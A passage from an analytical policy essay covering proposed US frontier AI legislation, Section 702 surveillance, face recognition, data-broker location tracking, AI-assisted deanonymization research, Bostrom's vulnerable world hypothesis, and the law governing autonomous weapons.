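Independent testing is also mostly optional. Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's requires it. The European code lets a company skip it if its model resembles one already considered safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry thought even this limited requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". CAISI's experts can test models that companies give them, but a company could in principle end its agreement.

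No American law gives officials a general power to stop a release because a model is unsafe. California and New York can fine a developer for breaking its safety plan, but the fine would normally come after the damage had begun. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, though it does not approve models before release. CSIS notes that the shutdown mechanism in SB 1047 was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and the later state bills left it out.

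Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed reviving the mechanism in July. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This would be useful for a model on the developer's own servers, but would do little about an open-weight model once other people have copies.

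Open-weight models are a problem for the other duties too. The heaviest duties in California and New York do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a state would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American business. Nearly all the useful precautions for open-weight models have to be taken before release.

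### Three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would have independent organisations check developers' models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The checks would fill much of the gap in outside testing. It is less clear what a developer would have to do to pass, since without a standard the checkers would have to rely largely on their own judgement or the company's plan.

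The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Licensing could stop a dangerous open-weight model before anybody copied it, which an order issued after release could not do.

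The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closest to covering internal use. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The outline also includes incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

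The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. This power is the most ambitious in any of the bills, and probably the hardest to use well, because an official would have to measure how fast a model's abilities were growing and decide what rate was too fast.

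Timing is the draft's biggest weakness. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The voluntary arrangements would have to fill most of the gap until then, so supporters of the bill also have a reason to want the accord to work.

### The objections to a licence

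A licence is the clearest departure from permissionless innovation, and its opponents object first to the delay. In the earlier example, a technology produced benefits worth 10 a year and a review cut the chance of harm by five percentage points. If a 30-day review delayed the release by the full 30 days, the delay would lose benefits worth about 0.8, and the review would be worthwhile for any unrepairable harm greater than 16. The harm would have to be greater than 49 to justify a 90-day review, and greater than 165 to justify one that took 9.9 months, the American drug regulator's median after Congress set deadlines. A longer review might also find more faults, which would lower the last two figures. The objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended review than against one with a short deadline.

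Another objection is that licences protect established companies, which can afford them more easily. CSIS notes that OpenAI itself called for licensing powerful models in 2023. The White House says its approach avoids "picking winners and losers". But a new company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a safety review too. The objection would be more serious if Congress set the threshold low enough to cover start-ups that only adapt other people's models.

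Large companies don't always want strict rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. If established companies expected to profit most from tough licensing, Anthropic would probably have asked for stricter rules.

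Opponents can also doubt that officials would know enough to decide. Nobody has a test that proves a frontier model safe, so a cautious regulator might refuse too many models, while a rushed one might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. The lack of a test is a good reason to fund CAISI before giving it a veto, but it also weakens the case for trusting the companies, since they don't have one either.

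Political abuse is the risk of licensing that should trouble its supporters most. A government that can refuse a licence for safety reasons may also refuse one because it dislikes a company or the opinions in its model's output. Trump has already ordered federal agencies not to use models with what he considers ideological biases, and a future president could object to different biases. Congress could reduce this danger by allowing refusals only for specified physical and security harms, and by letting developers appeal to a court.

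The danger remains even if the review is voluntary. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licence as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A company that sells to the government and fears export controls may find it hard to refuse an invitation to submit its model for review, and the framework for that review is unpublished. A licensing statute would at least have to state publicly what the government may demand.

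## Should limits on surveillance be lifted?

Lifting limits on surveillance would give officials more power over the general public, whereas licensing AI models would give them more power over only a few companies. Many people who want fewer rules for technology companies therefore want more for the police and the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute, which asks Congress to regulate AI lightly, has spent months trying to get the FBI's records of improper searches. In June it complained that the FBI planned to release the first 128 pages on 15 August, two months after the law that allowed the searches was due to expire (Cato Institute, 2026).

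A person can consistently support allowing new products by default and keeping limits on government surveillance. The case for allowing products by default depends on customers being able to refuse a bad product and victims being able to sue. People can't refuse police surveillance, and those who never learn that an agency searched their messages have no reason to sue.

Repealing a statute that authorises surveillance also restrains the American agency relying on it, because an agency usually needs legal authority to search, whereas a company may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Congress removed such an authority, more or less by accident, when it let Section 702 lapse in June 2026.

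### What Section 702 allows

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act normally requires the government to show a secret court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. The court approves general procedures once a year, and the agencies then choose their own targets and order American phone and internet companies to help. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

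The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect messages between an American and a target. The FBI receives messages from about 3% of the targets, those relevant to its national security investigations, and its agents can search these messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the fight over Section 702 is about these searches.

### The case against a warrant

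Officials value the programme highly, and the published evidence gives them good reason to. In 2025, information from it appeared in 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary. The CIA's director credited it with 70% of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. It also helped foreign police arrest people planning an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff's warning that "loss or reduction" of these powers would increase the risk to American forces.

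But most of this evidence concerns spying on foreigners, which a warrant rule for searches about Americans would not affect. The better argument against such a rule is that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, when they usually don't have probable cause. They may be checking a tip or trying to find out whether foreign hackers have broken into a company. They will never have probable cause against a hacking victim, who has done nothing wrong. The board's staff describe a 2023 case in which the FBI stopped a possible attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect. Searches under his name had provided important leads.

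Adam Klein (2026), a former chairman of the board, told senators in January that the reforms Congress passed in 2024 were already working and that Congress should not add a court-order requirement. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who has served on an intelligence committee longer than anyone else in Congress, argued in April that the programme could be reformed further without losing its security value.

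A warrant rule could hinder investigations less if it exempted emergencies and let potential victims consent to a search. Under a plan that Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee put forward in 2024, agents could search freely and would need a court order only to read the messages they found. The FBI ran 7,413 searches about Americans in 2025, or about 20 a day, and a judge would see only the ones that turned up something an agent wanted to read. Agents with only a tip couldn't read those messages, so the plan would still hinder some investigations. In April 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212.

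### What the FBI did without one

Supporters of a warrant rely mainly on the FBI's record, as described in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers noticed a rising number of improper searches, many by agents who had misunderstood the rules. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI changed its systems in 2019, but reviewers found significant violations again in 2020 and 2021. Further changes followed, and Congress wrote many of them into law in 2024. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit it afterwards.

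The figures have improved greatly since then. Searches about Americans fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, from 57,094 to 7,413. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, puts compliance at 98.9%. If that rate held for all of 2025, about 80 searches broke the rules. The inspector general agreed that the widespread violations seemed to have stopped, but with only a year of data, he would not conclude that they had stopped for good. His caution seems right, given what happened after the 2019 changes. He also found that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and that the FBI planned to fold it into another division.

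But searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other "sensitive" subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. In a June letter, Wyden (2026) complained that the FBI had refused to explain the increase. The rise may have an innocent explanation, such as more foreign threats against politicians, but outsiders can't check it.

The totals may also be incomplete. Agents could use a filter in the FBI's database to pick out messages involving particular Americans. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the government did not track or audit these searches, so nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. The board's staff thought the filter probably added little risk to privacy, because it mostly showed agents results that a broader search had already returned.

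The surveillance court apparently took the matter more seriously. On 17 March 2026 it found "major compliance problems", according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The American Prospect (2026) reported that the ruling requires agencies to re-engineer their filter tools. The administration reportedly appealed. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked it to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it did not.

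The oversight board should be able to help settle such disagreements. In 2023 three of its five members recommended that a court approve searches about Americans, and two dissented. Trump has since dismissed those three, and Beth Williams, one of the dissenters, was the only member left when the staff issued their report. The staff's figures are still useful, but they can't replace the judgement of a full board with members from both parties.

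### After the lapse

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, the day after the House failed to extend it. It was the first lapse since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

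The surveillance itself has continued. The court had approved it for another year in March, and its orders remain valid until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits. Defense One (2026) reported that it was less clear whether agencies could add new targets. Once the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. It could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders, so the programme would mostly end.

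The expiry date has given critics a strong bargaining position, because the power lapses if Congress does nothing. In November Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before January, because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms. Congress had not renewed the law by late November.

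### Cameras and faces

The effects of street cameras are easier to measure than those of secret searches. In a 2019 meta-analysis, the criminologist Eric Piza and three co-authors pooled the results of 76 evaluations of closed-circuit television (CCTV). Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The fall was about 37% in car parks, but cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras that someone actively watched worked better than those that only recorded.

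This is good evidence for putting cameras in car parks but fairly weak evidence for covering a whole city with them. However, it may understate what cameras could do in future, because software could monitor every screen, which most cities can't pay people to do.

Police forces make a similar case for face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras compared more than three million faces with a list of wanted people and raised ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Few police methods misidentify people so rarely. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, and the figures don't show how many of the 962 arrests officers would have made without the technology.

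The best-known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States came from a different use of it, in which detectives search a large collection of photographs for someone who resembles a face in a crime video. Suppose the software mistakes one stranger for another once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs would then produce about 100 false matches, and if the culprit's photograph isn't in the collection, every match is wrong. A match should therefore count only as a tip, but some officers have treated it as an identification.

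*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists several of the resulting lawsuits. Randal Reid's suit against a Louisiana parish ended in a $200,000 settlement in 2025. Porcha Woodruff sued after Detroit police arrested her while she was pregnant. Detroit police had also arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and he settled in 2024 after the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. That agreement is a success for after-the-fact enforcement, though it took more than four years. Williams was able to sue because he knew that software had identified him, which police don't always tell a suspect.

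Congress has passed no law specifically on police face recognition, and state laws on biometrics (measurements of the body, such as faceprints and fingerprints) mostly apply to companies. The best known is an Illinois law that has required private companies to get written consent before collecting someone's biometric data since 2008. People can sue under it for $1,000 to $5,000. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company, no matter how many times it scanned them. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

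The Illinois law has had effects beyond Illinois. Clearview AI built a face-search service from billions of photographs copied from the internet. To settle a suit under the law in 2022, it agreed to stop selling access to most private buyers nationwide, though it can still sell to police forces outside Illinois. A later class action gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, so their compensation depends on the company's value.

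General consumer law has also limited surveillance in at least one case. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned companies and governments from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV, which is how Clearview built its own. It also bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

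These bans would not have prevented the Detroit arrests, because they don't cover searches of recorded footage. The Act classifies such searches as high-risk, and the Commission's digital omnibus proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The Act also exempts national security entirely.

### How an agency can buy your movements

In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people who give information to a bank or a phone company can no longer reasonably expect it to stay private. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, American police could get many business records without a warrant for decades. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to apply the doctrine to a phone company's records of which cell towers a phone had connected to, because they reveal nearly everywhere a person goes. Police now generally need a warrant for these records.

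The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police obtained a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to let Google record his movements. On 29 June six of the nine justices rejected both arguments. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that police can still get location histories with a valid warrant.

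Suppose an agency wants to know who visits a particular mosque without asking a judge for permission. The process begins with something like a weather app. A user lets the app see the phone's location to get a local forecast. The app's maker earns extra money by passing the location and an identification number for the phone to advertising companies. A data broker collects such records from many apps and combines them.

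The agency pays the broker for access, draws a box around the mosque on a map and follows the phones found there to their owners' homes. The broker may not know a user's name, but a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to connect to someone who lives there. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of phone data.

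Government agencies buy personal data from brokers without a judge's approval. A 1986 law stops phone companies from giving customer records to the government without a legal order, but it generally doesn't cover brokers. Agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply either, because any advertiser could buy the same data and nobody is forced to hand it over. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it had bought.

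The argument has some force, since a detective doesn't need a warrant to buy a newspaper, but *Chatrie* weakens it considerably. The majority held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their location even after they let a company record it, and the weather app's user agreed to much the same thing as Chatrie did. The remaining difference is that police compelled Google and would pay the broker. A court might find that this makes no difference to the person being tracked. Or it might reason that nobody can expect privacy in something that is openly for sale, in which case the data market would shrink a constitutional right. A court can decide the question only if somebody brings a case, and people rarely find out that an agency has bought their data.

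The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close most of this gap by requiring agencies to get a court order before buying data that they would need an order to demand. The House passed the bill by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and no similar bill has become law since.

The bill suits libertarians because it restricts government purchases of data but leaves private trade alone. A blackmailer or a stalker could therefore still buy the data. Preventing that would require rules on apps and brokers, which would probably bring some of the costs that economists found in the GDPR.

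### When watching people gets cheap

Both the law and the labour required have limited surveillance. Following a suspect takes several officers, and someone has to listen to the calls and read the letters, so even governments with few scruples have had to choose whom to watch. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

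Lermen and colleagues measured this for one task, finding the person behind a pseudonymous account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the names and links, then gave an AI agent a description of each user based on their posts. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave up on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. A skilled investigator could have found the same clues but might have needed hours for each person.

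The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, partly because they had not been hiding. In a harder test, they tried to match the accounts of people who had posted in different film forums on Reddit. When they required 99% of the matches to be right, they found only 2.8% of the pairs. An agency that searched a million accounts at that rate would still identify 28,000 people, although matching would probably get harder with so many candidates. Also, one in ten of the names in the Hacker News test belonged to somebody else, and an agency might not check them all.

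Surveillance can also affect people nobody is investigating. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Changes in the news may explain part of the fall. But even a smaller effect would be a loss, because reading about terrorism is legal and voters need to know something about it.

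AI monitoring weakens existing limits on surveillance even if no one repeals them. A rule that lets an agency keep millions of messages is less worrying when its staff have time to read only a few thousand than when AI can read them all. Companies can refuse to help, as Anthropic did over mass domestic surveillance in its dispute with the Pentagon, but their refusal doesn't bind their competitors.

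### A reason to watch everyone

None of the arguments for Section 702 or street cameras would justify monitoring the whole population all the time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes circumstances that might justify it.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation has unusually strong controls. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

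A government could not keep such a secret for long or remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would go ahead anyway, or over 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. The only remaining defence would be to stop each of them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what this might involve, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and forwards anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

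Even a very accurate system would miss some bombers and flag many innocent people. If it caught 99.9% of 8,000 would-be bombers, eight would still get through, and each could destroy a city. If it also flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, officers would have to deal with about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every bomber. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, there would be strong support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

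Bostrom doesn't say that governments should build the system. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and he warns that the same technology could protect a despot from rebellion or leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises Bostrom, its author accepts that Bostrom is offering one reason for surveillance and not a final judgement. A lasting tyranny might be as bad as some of the disasters the system would prevent, so the argument works only if the system reduces the risk of disaster by more than it increases the risk of tyranny.

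The argument also gives little support for lifting current limits. Searching an American's emails without a warrant, or buying a record of who visits a mosque, would do almost nothing to stop someone with no foreign contacts from building a bomb in a kitchen. For threats that depend on scarce equipment or skills, Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

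Those measures are advance rules, which is a problem for people who oppose both regulation and surveillance. If a technology let a few individuals kill millions, lawsuits and prison sentences would come too late, and a government could only restrict the technology or watch the people who might use it. Anyone who fears surveillance therefore has a good reason to accept licences for a few hundred laboratories and suppliers while that is still enough.

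## Should autonomous weapons be left without new rules?

Limits on autonomous weapons, like limits on surveillance, mostly restrain governments. The US Navy has used one such weapon, the Phalanx, since about 1980. This radar-guided gun can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without a sailor choosing the target. Few people want to ban it, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The dispute is mainly about weapons that would search a wide area, attack people or work without supervision. Most governments want a new treaty on these weapons, but the most powerful opponents say existing law is enough.

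### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies to every weapon, including those invented after governments wrote it. Its main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and aim only at military targets. A related rule protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. A commander might accept some risk to civilians to destroy a headquarters, but not to destroy one truck.

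Article 36 of the protocol requires a government that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of the rules as custom and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Suppose a commander launches a drone that circles until it detects an enemy air-defence radar and then dives on it. The radar is a lawful target, and the drone can recognise its signal. But the drone can't detect a family sheltering next to the radar, so the commander has to judge that risk before launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, a six-minute flight keeps the drone within 10 kilometres of its launch point. An hour's flight could take it 100 kilometres away, which makes the area it might search 100 times as large and gives civilians longer to move into it. Whether the attack is lawful therefore depends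 heavily on how long and how far the commander lets the drone search.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that the existing rules can handle such cases. They expect autonomy to grow in small steps and think governments should adapt the law to each one instead of drawing a line before anyone knows what the machines can do. Thierer makes a similar argument against early rules for commercial technology.

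The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, agrees that the law applies to autonomous weapons but doubts that it is enough. In 2021 it recommended banning those that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration and area, and supervision by a person. Firing an unpredictable weapon near civilians already seems to be illegal, but a more precise rule would still help, because each government reviews its own weapons under Article 36, usually in secret, and many have no regular procedure for doing so.

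Human Rights Watch raised a different problem in *Mind the Gap* (2015), that nobody may be responsible for what the machine does. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, its operator did not intend to kill civilians, and a war crime normally requires intent. Its programmer may not have foreseen the error. Lawsuits would rarely hold anyone responsible either, because American law largely protects the armed forces and their contractors from suits over combat.

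Military lawyers answer that a commander who launches a weapon without good reason to trust it is responsible for the result, and that the state remains responsible in any case. This answer works for a reckless launch, but less well when a careful commander launches a well-tested weapon that fails in a way nobody expected. Ordinary missiles also go astray, so this gap in responsibility isn't new, but it grows as machines make more decisions.

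### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known moral argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects robots to behave better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, and it won't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

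People under stress also tend to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Some of the crew believed the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the law of war and block any that broke it. He has also supported a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons until they meet a high enough standard, so even the leading advocate of ethical robots wants a kind of advance rule.

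In 2003, however, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Their supervision did not help much, because they had little time and little reason to doubt the machine. Human Rights Watch says that emotions also restrain soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on civilians.

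Machines can also fail together. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, stresses this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of wrongly killing a civilian during an operation. They would kill ten on average and almost never more than 25. Then suppose 1,000 drones run the same software, and in one operation out of 200 a fault makes every drone kill a civilian. The drones would kill only five civilians per operation on average, but they would kill 1,000 when the fault occurred. Testing might miss the fault, which has a 61% chance of not appearing in 100 trials. This doesn't refute Arkin, since the drones still kill half as many people on average, but it means that a good test record is weaker evidence for a machine than for a group of soldiers.

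Evidence from recent wars does little to settle the matter. In 2021 UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that a drone had chosen a person to attack or had killed anybody. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nobody has deployed them widely.

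The most encouraging figures come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software that guides drones without constant manual control could raise the share of attacks hitting their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. This matters a lot to an army whose enemy jams its radio links. But a person usually picks the target, so most of these drones are not fully autonomous weapons. The figures also don't show how many of the people hit were civilians.

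The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said the system was wrong about 10% of the time and officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli army disputed this account and described the system as a database that helps analysts. Lavender did not fire weapons, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it even if the report is accurate. No independent study has compared civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with deaths from soldiers doing the same job, so Arkin's claim remains a plausible prediction.

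### Speed, cheating and definitions

Armies have a strong reason to use autonomy in defence. If 50 drones attack a base at once, a crew that must approve each shot will probably be too slow. A treaty could exempt such defences, though, and most proposals would allow them.

Speed is more dangerous when both sides rely on it. Two automated forces could respond to each other's mistakes before any officer understood what was happening. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One wargame is weak evidence, but there is little other evidence available.

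The risk of cheating is a serious objection to a treaty. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, so an owner could make a drone autonomous after it passed inspection. Supporters can reply that a treaty may be useful even if some governments break it. Syria used poison gas after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the members still destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. This comparison somewhat overstates how well a new treaty would work, because gas had become much less useful to modern armies than autonomy is likely to be.

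A treaty would not bind militias or terrorists either. They could eventually buy or copy cheap autonomous drones, which worries both sides of the debate. The best remedy is probably to restrict sales and protect the software, which would be easier if governments agreed on what to restrict.

It is hard to define which autonomous weapons to ban. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would include the Phalanx. China's proposed definition is too narrow. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks classed weapons as unacceptable if they were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so armies would lose little by banning it. The Red Cross's approach looks more practical because it depends on what a weapon attacks and for how long. It would treat a gun that shoots at missiles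 differently from a drone that hunts people.

Some opponents would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. They argue that letting software decide to kill someone treats that person as data and violates human dignity. Anderson and Waxman's side can reply that bombing people from high altitude is no more respectful, and that it would be strange to prefer a method that kills more civilians. The reply is strong, but it depends on the machine actually killing fewer civilians.

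### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Its central clause requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the department never explained what "appropriate levels" means. The clause doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who launches the radar-hunting drone for an hour might satisfy it by choosing the time and place well.

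More specific clauses require the department to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Operators need clear ways to switch it on and off. People who use it must follow the law of war, and lawyers must review the weapon before development and again before use.

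Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy are among the three both times. The department must repeat the review if it substantially changes a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment. The table applies the definitions and exemptions to some examples.

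| Example | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone homes in on a tank its operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone searches for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised gun defends a crewed ship from a missile attack | Autonomous but exempt | No |
| The same gun chooses people as targets | Autonomous | Yes |
| A device jams enemy equipment by itself without physical or lethal force | Autonomous but exempt | No |
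| Software attacks a computer network by itself | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for supervised defences is sensible, but it would cover many of the situations in which the Patriot batteries failed. Exempt systems would still need testing and a legal review. For other systems, the deputy secretary may waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need".

Foreign sales follow the existing approval process. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

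The Department of Defense can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. It issued *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), amended it in 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. An official told DoD ManTech that the 2023 version was "a clarification, not a major change". The department seems not to have revised the directive in 2025 or 2026. Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the definitions in July 2026, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Since late 2023 the department has had to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but Congress has not made the directive's requirements law.

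The circumstances around the text have changed more than the text itself. A January 2026 memo by Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, included a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command, which Hegseth proposed two months before the memo. The command would presumably want quick approvals, and the officials who grant them work for Hegseth.

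### Thirteen years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members. In 2019 they agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons, but they have not agreed on what else to do. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a treaty that all the others want. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks and three voted against, but the vote cannot override the convention's consensus rule.

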